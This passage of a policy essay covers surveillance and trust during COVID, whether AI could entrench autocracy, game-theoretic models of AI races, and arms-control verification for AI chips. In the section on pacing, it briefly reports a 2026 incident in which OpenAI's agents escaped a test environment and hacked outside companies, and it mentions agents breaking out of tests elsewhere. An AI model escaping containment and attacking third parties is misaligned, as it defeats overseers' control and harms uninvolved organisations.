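Trust may have mattered as much as either. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* found that, across 177 countries, trust predicted infection rates but standard preparedness scores did not. If the link is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level everywhere might have cut infections by 40 per cent (plausible range 24 to 51 per cent), and the same improvement in trust in government might have cut them by 13 per cent. An LSE (2022) analysis found that trust was also associated with lower excess mortality among rich democracies,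 although generous welfare systems could explain part of this.

People who trust each other may stay at home when they are ill even if no one checks. Heavy surveillance could weaken this kind of cooperation, as it appears to have done in East Germany. A government might then need more monitoring to replace the trust it had destroyed.

### China's health codes

During the pandemic, China's government checked people through a phone app that gave each person a green, yellow or red health code. The colour could determine whether someone was allowed to travel, enter a public place or even leave home. Alibaba and other large technology companies supported the system. The system combined two steps of the monitoring chain, because once an official changed a code, every guard who looked at the phone enforced the decision without needing to know the reason.

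The codes let officials quickly restrict selected people across a huge population. It is hard to say how many infections they prevented, because China used them alongside lockdowns, mass testing and travel limits. Together these measures kept the virus from spreading widely in most of the country until 2022. But Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how the app also gave some people red codes by mistake, often with no explanation and no practical way to appeal.

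In 2022, a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province led customers to demand their money. Some planned to travel there to protest, and local officials reportedly turned their Covid health codes red to stop them. The officials could do this because changing a code apparently required no independent proof that the person had been exposed to the virus. Nothing suggests that Beijing designed the codes for this purpose, but it had given local officials a way to confine people without justifying it to a judge or a doctor.

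The system then ended abruptly. In October 2022, a protester on a Beijing bridge hung banners that attacked the country's "dictator". In November, people in many cities demonstrated against the lockdowns, holding up blank sheets of paper so that there were no words to censor. On 7 December, the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. Officials now stressed that the virus had weakened, while the police detained or pressured some of the protesters.

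Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", in which a government keeps its controls too strict until the costs force it to loosen them suddenly. They probably blame the codes too much. Long lockdowns would have angered people even if every code had been correct, and the economy was also suffering. But the episode shows that a government can know where almost everyone is and still misjudge how much more they will put up with. Knutsen and Kolvani's data stop more than a year before the controls ended, so their comparison leaves out the deaths that followed.

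### Could a bad government become permanent?

China's leaders changed course partly because people protested. A government that could prevent all protest might never have to. von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, argues that AI could remove the pressures that have made rulers share power. To reach the conclusion that a tyranny could last forever, the argument needs roughly these premises:

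1. Rulers granted political rights largely because they needed ordinary people as soldiers, taxpayers and skilled workers.
2. Automation will greatly reduce that need.
3. AI will make it cheap to prevent protests, revolts and coups.
4. AI will let a central government understand a complex society well enough to run it.
5. Neither a foreign rival nor a struggle over who rules next will bring the government down.

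Von Knebel defends versions of all but the last. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars, which fits the idea that rulers traded votes for military service. But von Knebel acknowledges that democracy is too recent to provide much data, and expects that in the near future drones will reduce the need for soldiers rather than end it.

The evidence on repression is mixed. Chinese police purchases of AI seem to have dampened unrest, and Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) write in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that surveillance has made it much harder to organise anonymously. Yet they also report that the China Dissent Monitor's count of protests has continued to rise. Some of that rise could come from better counting, and nobody knows how many protests there would have been without the surveillance.

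Repression still depends on people. Carrozza and colleagues emphasise that the Chinese Communist Party relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police as well as software. Iran used AI cameras to find women who broke its dress code, but millions of people still protested in all 31 provinces in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. Soldiers and militiamen can change sides or refuse to shoot. This objection would be much weaker if autonomous weapons, which cannot refuse for reasons of conscience, replaced the people who now carry out the repression.

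Better information may be the hardest part to achieve. Von Knebel thinks autocracies will probably overcome their traditional weakness with information, since AI can process far more data than Soviet planners could. But local officials can still distort the data, and frightened people pretend to be loyal. A government could survive without knowing what people think if it could stop them from acting together.

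Even if AI made a regime far more stable, it would not follow that the regime was permanent. Suppose a government has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year. Its chance of surviving a century is

0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13 per cent.

If AI cuts a regime's yearly risk of losing power to 0.2 per cent, its chance of surviving a century rises to 82 per cent, but its chance of surviving a thousand years is still only about 14 per cent. To last forever, a government would have to keep reducing the risk towards zero, including the risk from its rivals abroad and its own generals. A world government would have no foreign rivals, which is why Bostrom worries about one falling into the wrong hands. A tyranny that lasted 500 years would still be terrible for the people living under it.

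Carrozza and colleagues worry more about countries that are not yet fully autocratic, because their governments can now buy ready-made surveillance systems that China took decades to build. This worry is in tension with their point about human networks, since a government that buys the cameras but has no neighbourhood committees may get much less control than China has. It may still get enough to harass the opposition before an election.

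### Misuse in democracies

Democracies misuse monitoring too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The American company Flock Safety has cameras that read number plates in more than 6,000 cities. Businesses and homeowners' associations own much of the data, and informal sharing has let federal agencies get round state laws that restrict its use. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition. No specific law governs the technology, and outside auditors found that officers had wide discretion over how to use it.

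The worst abuses in the study happened under an autocracy and in a war. In Xinjiang, Chinese police combine biometric, medical, location and phone data to pick out members of the Uyghur minority for detention. In Gaza, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender, which had an error rate of about 10 per cent, to recommend people as targets. The military said analysts checked each target against international law. According to investigative reports, analysts spent about 20 seconds confirming that each target was male.

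Sania and colleagues conclude that a country's type of government does not fully explain which systems have dangerous features. But their study cannot show that the type of government makes little difference, because they chose six systems that had enough public documentation and looked for features that enable abuse, leaving those that prevent it for later research.

### Limits on surveillance, and whether they hold

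The simplest way to limit a monitoring system is to allow it only one purpose. Moscow introduced facial recognition on its metro as a convenient way to pay fares, but by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. They arrested some past protesters ahead of public holidays, before any protest had taken place. Russia's law on biometric data offered no protection because it exempts the police and intelligence services. Nikolay Glukhin, an activist whom the metro's cameras had helped to identify, won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but by then Russia had stopped recognising the court.

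Independent audits work better when the auditors can see what happened and someone is willing to act on their findings. American police officers must give a reason for each search of Flock's data, but investigators found many reasons too vague to check. Amsterdam's example is more encouraging. The city tested an algorithm called SlimmeCheck that looked for welfare fraud, and found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens. After a series of audits, the city scrapped it. Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied, this was the only one officials had formally dismantled. But it was still a pilot, which made it fairly easy to give up, and one city is not much evidence.

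Expiry dates force politicians to decide again whether to keep a power, and the record of the American Patriot Act suggests that they usually do. Congress gave 16 of the act's surveillance powers an expiry date in 2001, and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020. An expiry date may still be useful because it makes the government defend the power in public, but it cannot guarantee that the power will end.

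Cryptography can go further by keeping information out of officials' hands. Bullock and colleagues discuss methods for proving one fact about a set of data without revealing the rest. Adding up secret numbers is a simple example. Suppose a customer has split a large AI training run among four cloud companies. The legal limit is 100 units of computing, and each company has sold the customer 75. They can find the total without telling each other their own figures:

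1. Company A picks a large secret number, say 412, adds its 75 and passes 487 to company B.
2. B adds its 75 and passes on 562.
3. C adds its 75 and passes on 637.
4. D adds its 75 and returns 712 to A.
5. A subtracts 412 and announces a total of 300, three times the limit.

B sees only 487, and cannot tell how much of it is A's real figure. A regulator would learn that the customer had broken the limit, but nothing about the companies' other customers. The method fails if a company lies about its figure, or if the customer uses four different names. Two companies can also cheat by sharing the numbers they saw. If B and D do so, they can work out C's figure. More advanced methods can prevent some of this cheating, but they cannot correct a false record.

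The same approach could have made the health codes harder to abuse. Laboratories could have sent digitally signed test results to people's phones, and guards could have checked the signatures without a central database. Officials in Henan would then have had no code to turn red, although they could still have closed the roads or told laboratories to withhold results.

These methods protect people only from uses of data that the system makes impossible, and a government can replace the system. Officials will also sometimes have good reasons to see more, such as when a total shows that someone has broken the limit. Bullock and colleagues suggest "authorized privacy piercing" for carefully defined cases. If the agency that wants the data also decides which cases qualify, people have to trust it much as they would without the cryptography.

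## How rivalry changes what monitoring is used for

Even a government that never used its monitoring against its critics might let its AI developers take risks. Making them slow down puts its own country at a disadvantage, because a rival that carries on can catch up or pull ahead. A state with strong monitoring and administrative capacity can stop its companies from free-riding on each other's caution, but no authority can stop governments from doing the same.

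### A game between two states

Imagine two states that each choose between caution and racing to build powerful AI. The made-up numbers below show how good each outcome is for the state making the choice, on a scale where a disaster counts as 0:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 6 | 1 |
| Race | 10 | 3 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had been cautious. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Watching the rival more closely doesn't help, because each state would race even if it were certain that the other was being cautious.

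The game changes if both governments expect racing to end badly. Suppose they believe that the chance of a disaster for both countries is 50 per cent if one state races and 60 per cent if both do. Multiplying each number by the chance of avoiding disaster gives:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 6 | 0.5 |
| Race | 5 | 1.2 |

Caution is now the best response to a cautious rival, though racing is still the best response to a racing one. A government that thinks its rival will be cautious with probability *q* should be cautious too if

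6*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) > 5*q* + 1.2(1 − *q*),

which means *q* must be above about 0.41. Good information about the rival's behaviour now matters, because it can move *q* across that line.

The outcome depends heavily on how much a second racer adds to the danger. If it raised the chance of disaster to 90 per cent, racing against a racing rival would be worth only 0.3, and a worried government would do better to hold back alone, which is worth 0.5. Mutual restraint also requires both governments to be worried. If one considers the danger exaggerated, it will race, and in the original example the other would then race too, because racing would be worth 1.2 to it and holding back alone only 0.5.

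### How teams trade safety for speed

Real developers can be more or less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built this into a model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
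4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team values a disaster and a rival's success equally. When µ is high, skill matters more than dropping precautions, which can gain a team at most one point.

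Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, it depends on what the teams know:

- If they know nobody's capability, including their own, both choose complete safety.
- If each knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number.
- If each knows both capabilities, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, or at 1 if the lead is larger than that.

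A leader that knows its rival is close can't afford more safety, because the rival has nothing to lose and could overtake it by dropping every precaution. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.6. The chance of disaster is then:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's capability is 1.4 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Rival's capability is 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
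| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The averages for the last two columns come from these formulas, which apply to two teams when µ is at least 1 + *e*:

own capability known: (1 + *e*)² / 3µ² = 4/12 = 33 per cent

both known: 1 − µ/3*e* + (µ − *e*)³ / 3*e*µ² = 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 42 per cent.

Knowing the rival's strength makes a race safer when the gap is wide and much more dangerous when it is narrow. In this case, the added danger in close races is large enough that knowing the rival's strength raises the average danger.

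Less hostility lowers the risk, and with an enmity of 0.5 the two averages fall to 19 and 23 per cent. More competitors usually raise it. If five teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, the risk would be 60 per cent instead of 0. A government that could merge its country's developers might therefore make a race safer, which is a point in favour of central direction, although the merged developer would still face foreign rivals.

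Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 resembled the case where nobody knows anything, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. By late 2026, developers were publishing test scores for each new model, and the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the leaders. That looks more like the 80 per cent case, except that companies reveal much less about models they haven't released.

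### What luck changes

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of its assumptions but added luck. In their version, a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if it is 5 and 98 per cent if it is 20.

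When luck matters more, dropping precautions improves a state's odds by less, so states keep more of their precautions. Information can then make the race safer, because a weak state that knows it is far behind tends to give up, while one that can only guess may gamble. In a simulation with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, knowing both capabilities was safer than knowing only one's own when *m* was below 6, and more dangerous when *m* was above 6. The two models agree about bitter rivals in a highly decisive race, the only kind the earlier model allows.

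Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented the rush. Accurate information had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that their rival was close and they sped up their own satellite programme. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it.

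Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. If a developer could use automated research to turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, *m* would be high, and publishing accurate comparisons of American and Chinese models could be dangerous. If rivals can always catch up within months, the same comparisons might calm them.

Both models concern knowledge of a rival's capability, and neither lets a state see how careful its rival is before choosing its own level of safety. In the two-state game, seeing that a rival was cautious could make caution worthwhile. The models therefore give reason to worry about revealing which state is ahead, but little reason to oppose monitoring of safety.

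Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if democracies care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies do. A democracy then takes fewer precautions against an autocratic rival than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners. But they assume this difference between regimes, based partly on research about military casualties, so it is not evidence that China is less careful with AI.

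### Watching for spies instead of accidents

A state in a close race has secrets to protect, so officials who could be looking for unsafe experiments may look for leaks instead. The Soviet biological weapons programme worked in "closed cities" that most maps left out. The state monitored these cities intensively, largely to keep ordinary citizens out, but one of the programme's laboratories still caused a deadly anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

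Secrecy also weakens accident reporting. A foreign government could learn about an AI agent's abilities from a report that the agent broke out of its test environment, so officials have a reason to classify such reports. Independent researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating and the gaps in American air monitoring, but they could not examine classified reports.

The best evidence for such a shift in China is that the security minister, Chen Yixin, lists espionage among AI's main dangers, and that the government has proposed controls on AI exports. The best evidence against it is that Chinese companies still publish the weights of some of their strongest models, which a government preoccupied with secrecy would be unlikely to allow.

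The United States has moved towards secrecy in some ways. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited undefined national security concerns. It may have feared misuse as well as espionage, but a rule based on nationality does nothing about an accident in an American laboratory. But during a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The hotline would be of little use if both governments classified everything worth reporting.

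### Exempting the projects that matter most

A government may also apply its safety rules to everyone except the developers it most needs. Barnett thinks states may refuse to let inspectors track chips in sensitive military data centres, and may stockpile chips if they see a ban coming. A state with excellent monitoring would know where its own chips were, but other countries would not.

China's rules on generative AI exempt organisations that don't offer a service to the public, so neither an army laboratory nor a university would have to file its models with the regulator. Because the exemption also covers universities, rivalry may not be the reason for it. CFR adds that, in the same month as the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, to carry out offensive cyber operations.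 The American government was apparently using abilities that it considered too dangerous for foreigners. It had little need for an exemption, because the United States has no general federal safety rule for frontier models.

There is little evidence that either country waives its AI safety rules for the sake of the race, though a waiver for a military project would probably be secret. The Manhattan Project suggests that the habit of taking risks to win a race can outlast the rivalry that caused it. According to a history that Emery-Xu's paper cites, the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

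### Mobilising for the race

Rivalry gives a government a reason to use its administrative reach to develop technology faster. China's planners have built power lines and data centres for AI and pressed companies to buy domestic chips, partly because of American export controls. However, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that limited resources and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways too. A hospital that adopts an existing model under the AI Plus programme does not speed up the development of a more dangerous one.

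Democracies can mobilise just as hard. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944, and NASA received more than 4 per cent of the federal budget from 1964 to 1966. Neither effort required close surveillance of the population. Private money funds most of the American AI effort, so Washington has less direct control over how much of that money goes to safety.

### The argument over pacing in 2026

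On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the first game above to describe the companies' position.

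A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. Willison (2026) reports that it had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics called the signatories naive about China and asked why they needed Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The two-state game suggests an answer to the second criticism, since a company that stops alone loses ground to those that don't.

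Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's could cause catastrophic damage. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
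2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The political scientist David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. In terms of the enforcement condition, evaluators raise the chance of detection but leave the penalty close to zero. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

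The government's first response was voluntary too. On 29 September, six American companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In November, Amodei called for legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which partly answers Karpf. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic has likewise urged the United States not to make it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up.

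A country can't slow down for long and stay ahead, because its lead is short. If it is three months ahead, it can delay reaching any given level of AI by three months before its rival gets there first. Slowing to half speed instead of stopping would make the lead last six months, but the country would make three months' progress in that time, so the total delay would still be three months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Slower progress in America might also slow Chinese developers who learn from American models, and export controls might lengthen the lead, but both effects would have to be large to gain that much time.

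Lifland (2026) makes a stronger version of this objection in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires a deal with China. He would pause research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. In the second game above, the pause is meant to raise China's estimate of *q*. It would fail if Chinese leaders saw little danger, because they would then race no matter what the Americans did.

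Bauschard (2026) agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If a rival's lead is less harmful than Amodei fears, enmity in the race models should be set lower, and racing is harder to justify.

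President Xi and China's internet regulator have begun to mention loss of control over AI, though Chen still wants the country to move fast. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published a detailed account of an earlier Anthropic proposal for leading laboratories to slow down or pause together, and noted its strict limitations. The centre does not speak for the government. These worries make the second game a better description of the two countries than it was, but they don't commit China to slowing down.

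### Capacity built in order to compete

Rivalry can also increase a state's capacity to govern. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states developed largely because war forced rulers to raise taxes and build the offices to collect them. The United States began withholding income tax from most workers' wages in 1943 to pay for the Second World War, and still does. But these gains can be lost. Britain introduced an income tax in 1799 to fight France, abolished it in 1816 and did not bring it back until 1842.

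Similarly, American officials want to track AI chips mainly to keep them out of China, and developers have built ways to check a chip's location that hardly anyone would have paid for otherwise. A reliable record of where the chips are could later help enforce safety rules. But competition with China gives Washington much less reason to learn what American companies do with the chips they buy legally, which a government would also need to know to prevent accidents at home.

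## Whether a closely monitored state can make credible promises

A government's record of where its chips are will reassure a rival only if the rival believes it. A state that controls its companies well can order them to stop a dangerous training run and check that they obeyed. But it can also order them to continue in secret and show inspectors a different site. Monitoring capacity therefore mainly helps a state keep its promises, rather than prove to a rival that it has kept them.

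Proof matters in the two-state game in which both governments fear a disaster. There, caution made sense only for a government that put the chance of its rival being cautious above about 0.41. Suppose a government starts at 0.3, and inspectors then visit the rival and find nothing wrong. If they would have caught a breach 60 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.52,

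which is enough for caution. If they would have caught a breach only 20 per cent of the time, it rises to just 0.35. The government then races, even if its rival has kept every promise.

### How much an inspector may see

Two rivals can both save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors look anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors would also learn other things. For example, someone who searches a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

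A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspectors must be likely enough to detect cheating that a state is better off complying. But they must not learn so much that their own government would gain more from using the information in a war or an arms race than from keeping the deal.

A made-up example shows how narrow the range of workable inspections can be. A state would gain 10 by cheating and lose 20 if its rival caught it, so the chance of detection has to exceed 50 per cent to deter it. Spies and satellites alone provide a 30 per cent chance. Inspections can raise this, but every 10 percentage points they add also reveal secrets worth 2 to the rival. The rival gains 6 from the deal and will break it if the secrets are worth more than that. Inspections therefore have to add more than 20 points but no more than 30.

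| Situation | Detection without inspections | Highest safe level of detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 60% | A deal with limited inspections |
| The sites hold twice as many secrets | 30% | 45% | No deal |
| Cheating looks like civilian work | 10% | 40% | No deal |
| Satellites improve | 55% | 85% | A deal without inspections |

Coe and Vaynman use a more elaborate model with repeated bargaining, but the outcome depends on the same two requirements. Their model implies that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

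The great powers' negotiations between the world wars fit the argument well. The powers limited large warships, which took years to build in the open where spies could count them, but failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the Cold War and in Iraq, and calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure covers all spending on those races, whether or not the trade-off caused it. Governments that dislike a deal for other reasons can also use secrecy as an excuse to reject it.

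Iraq is the most relevant case because it was a police state that could not prove it had stopped its banned weapons programmes. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended them by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its staff could have learned how to reach him. Saddam had reason to fear this because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to sites connected with his security, senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

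### Why AI chips are a hard case

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how arms control works for technologies with both civilian and military uses, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies that work to AI. Inspectors have to look more closely when military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. That closer look reveals more secrets if the technology is also integrated with other sensitive activities.

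AI chips do badly on both counts. The same chips can run a hospital's chatbot, analyse satellite images for an army or train a banned model, and the building looks much the same from outside. To tell these uses apart, inspectors might need to know what software is running in a building that also holds a company's model parameters and its customers' data. This combines the second and third rows of the example above.

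*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It finds more promise in a limit on developing superintelligence alone, which would not require an ideal trade-off. That is plausible if both governments expect superintelligence to end in disaster, because each would then gain more from the deal and less from cheating, and so could accept a wider range of trade-offs.

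The credibility of a promise also depends on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, which takes a few large plants, with a ban on turning existing material into bombs, which a small team could do at almost any military base. Training a frontier model resembles producing bomb material because it still needs very large data centres, while running a stolen or published model is closer to turning existing material into a bomb.

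### Two Soviet promises

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. The treaty bans the development and stockpiling of these weapons but doesn't provide for inspections. In the early 1970s the government set up Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that about 60,000 people worked on the whole programme at its peak in the late 1980s, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. Alibek had left for the United States and may have had reasons to exaggerate, but historians also put the number in the tens of thousands.

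The programme relied on the state's control over its people. Many employees knew only their part of the work, and the secret police, the KGB, watched them. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat and the KGB took hospital records. The American government voiced suspicions in 1980, but some American scientists found the meat explanation plausible.

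The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private, their experts visited several sites in 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Iraq's hidden biological programme came to light in a similar way, when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Both governments had kept very large secrets for years, and outsiders could not count on a defection to reveal them.

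The other promise, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, went much better. In it, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to eliminate all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could not track these missiles because they were small and carried on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s the Americans had proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections either, because they would have exposed American stealth technology to Soviet spies.

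The negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty protected military secrets by giving inspectors less access. The Americans proposed watching one missile factory closely, with a sensor at the exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides knew that some violations might go undetected, but by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

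So a closed state can accept inspections and comply with them, but the Soviet Union was becoming less closed at the time. According to Coe and Vaynman, its political leaders had concluded that the generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman later argued, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), that political uncertainty at home can make arms control possible. A confident government in firm control of its country might have refused inspections.

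The treaty's end shows that detecting violations is not enough to enforce an agreement. Inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, but did not withdraw until 2019. NIPP (2026), a publication of an American defence think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. If so, a rival may expect to get away with a breach even when American intelligence is good.

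### Are democracies easier to believe?

Outsiders can learn a lot about a democracy without its government's help. Newspapers report on military affairs, and private companies own many of the sites that matter. Coe and Vaynman therefore predict that open states will find it easier to make arms agreements with each other, but they leave the prediction for others to test. Their Cold War evidence gives it some support. American officials thought their country's openness put it at a disadvantage, so they wanted inspections more than the Soviet Union did.

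But democracies don't always welcome inspectors. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces because it had run down its stocks of war material and did not want France to find out. The minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

Democratic governments can also keep secrets from their own press for some time. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to produce a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Some arms-control experts disputed the government's claim that the work was defensive and complied with the Biological Weapons Convention. The first project had begun about four years earlier. The Soviet programme was vastly larger and had run for more than a decade under the treaty when Pasechnik defected. This comparison favours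 democracies, but two cases can't establish how much faster they usually expose a breach. Courts help less than the press because secret military projects rarely come before them.

Elections create a different doubt, because a rival may believe what a democracy shows it today and still wonder whether the next president will keep the country's promises. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement it had made with Iran three years earlier, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying with its limits.

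A democratic government might also promise more on AI than it can deliver. The US government, for example, has no general legal power to halt a training run. The Chinese government could probably impose a limit on its companies more easily, but outsiders would find it harder to confirm that it had done so.

### What inspectors of AI would check

The most demanding plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues. The United States and China would lead a council that ran the agreement, and other countries would join. The rules depend on how much computing a training run uses:

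- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** banned.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** allowed with approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10²²:** free.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored ones. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need

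10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 156 million seconds,

or about five years, to reach the banned level. They would pass the lower threshold in 18 days, so someone could carry out a small unapproved training run without an inspector nearby. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, because better methods would otherwise make the limits useless.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from the checking instead of a particular ban. Their methods could support many rules, such as a requirement to test a model for its usefulness in making weapons before releasing it widely. They cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm four things:

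1. The models and outputs a developer declares came from the computing it declares.
2. Those models have the properties the rules require, such as an acceptable test result.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
4. There are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. The technical methods could analyse data confidentially, much as the sensor at the missile factory protected the designs of permitted missiles. But many of them do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state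 could get round them until research makes substantial progress.

That leaves people for now, and close surveillance could weaken all three of the methods that rely on them. Suppose each has an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a breach. Together they would expose it with a probability of

1 − 0.7³ = 66 per cent.

If the security service watched the staff, coached them for interviews and hunted for foreign spies, it might cut each chance to 10 per cent, which would lower the total to 27 per cent. The three chances would also stop being independent, because the same officers would be working against every method. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from the state, but these would require a government to let its citizens give information to foreigners. Few governments of any kind would allow that for a secret military project.

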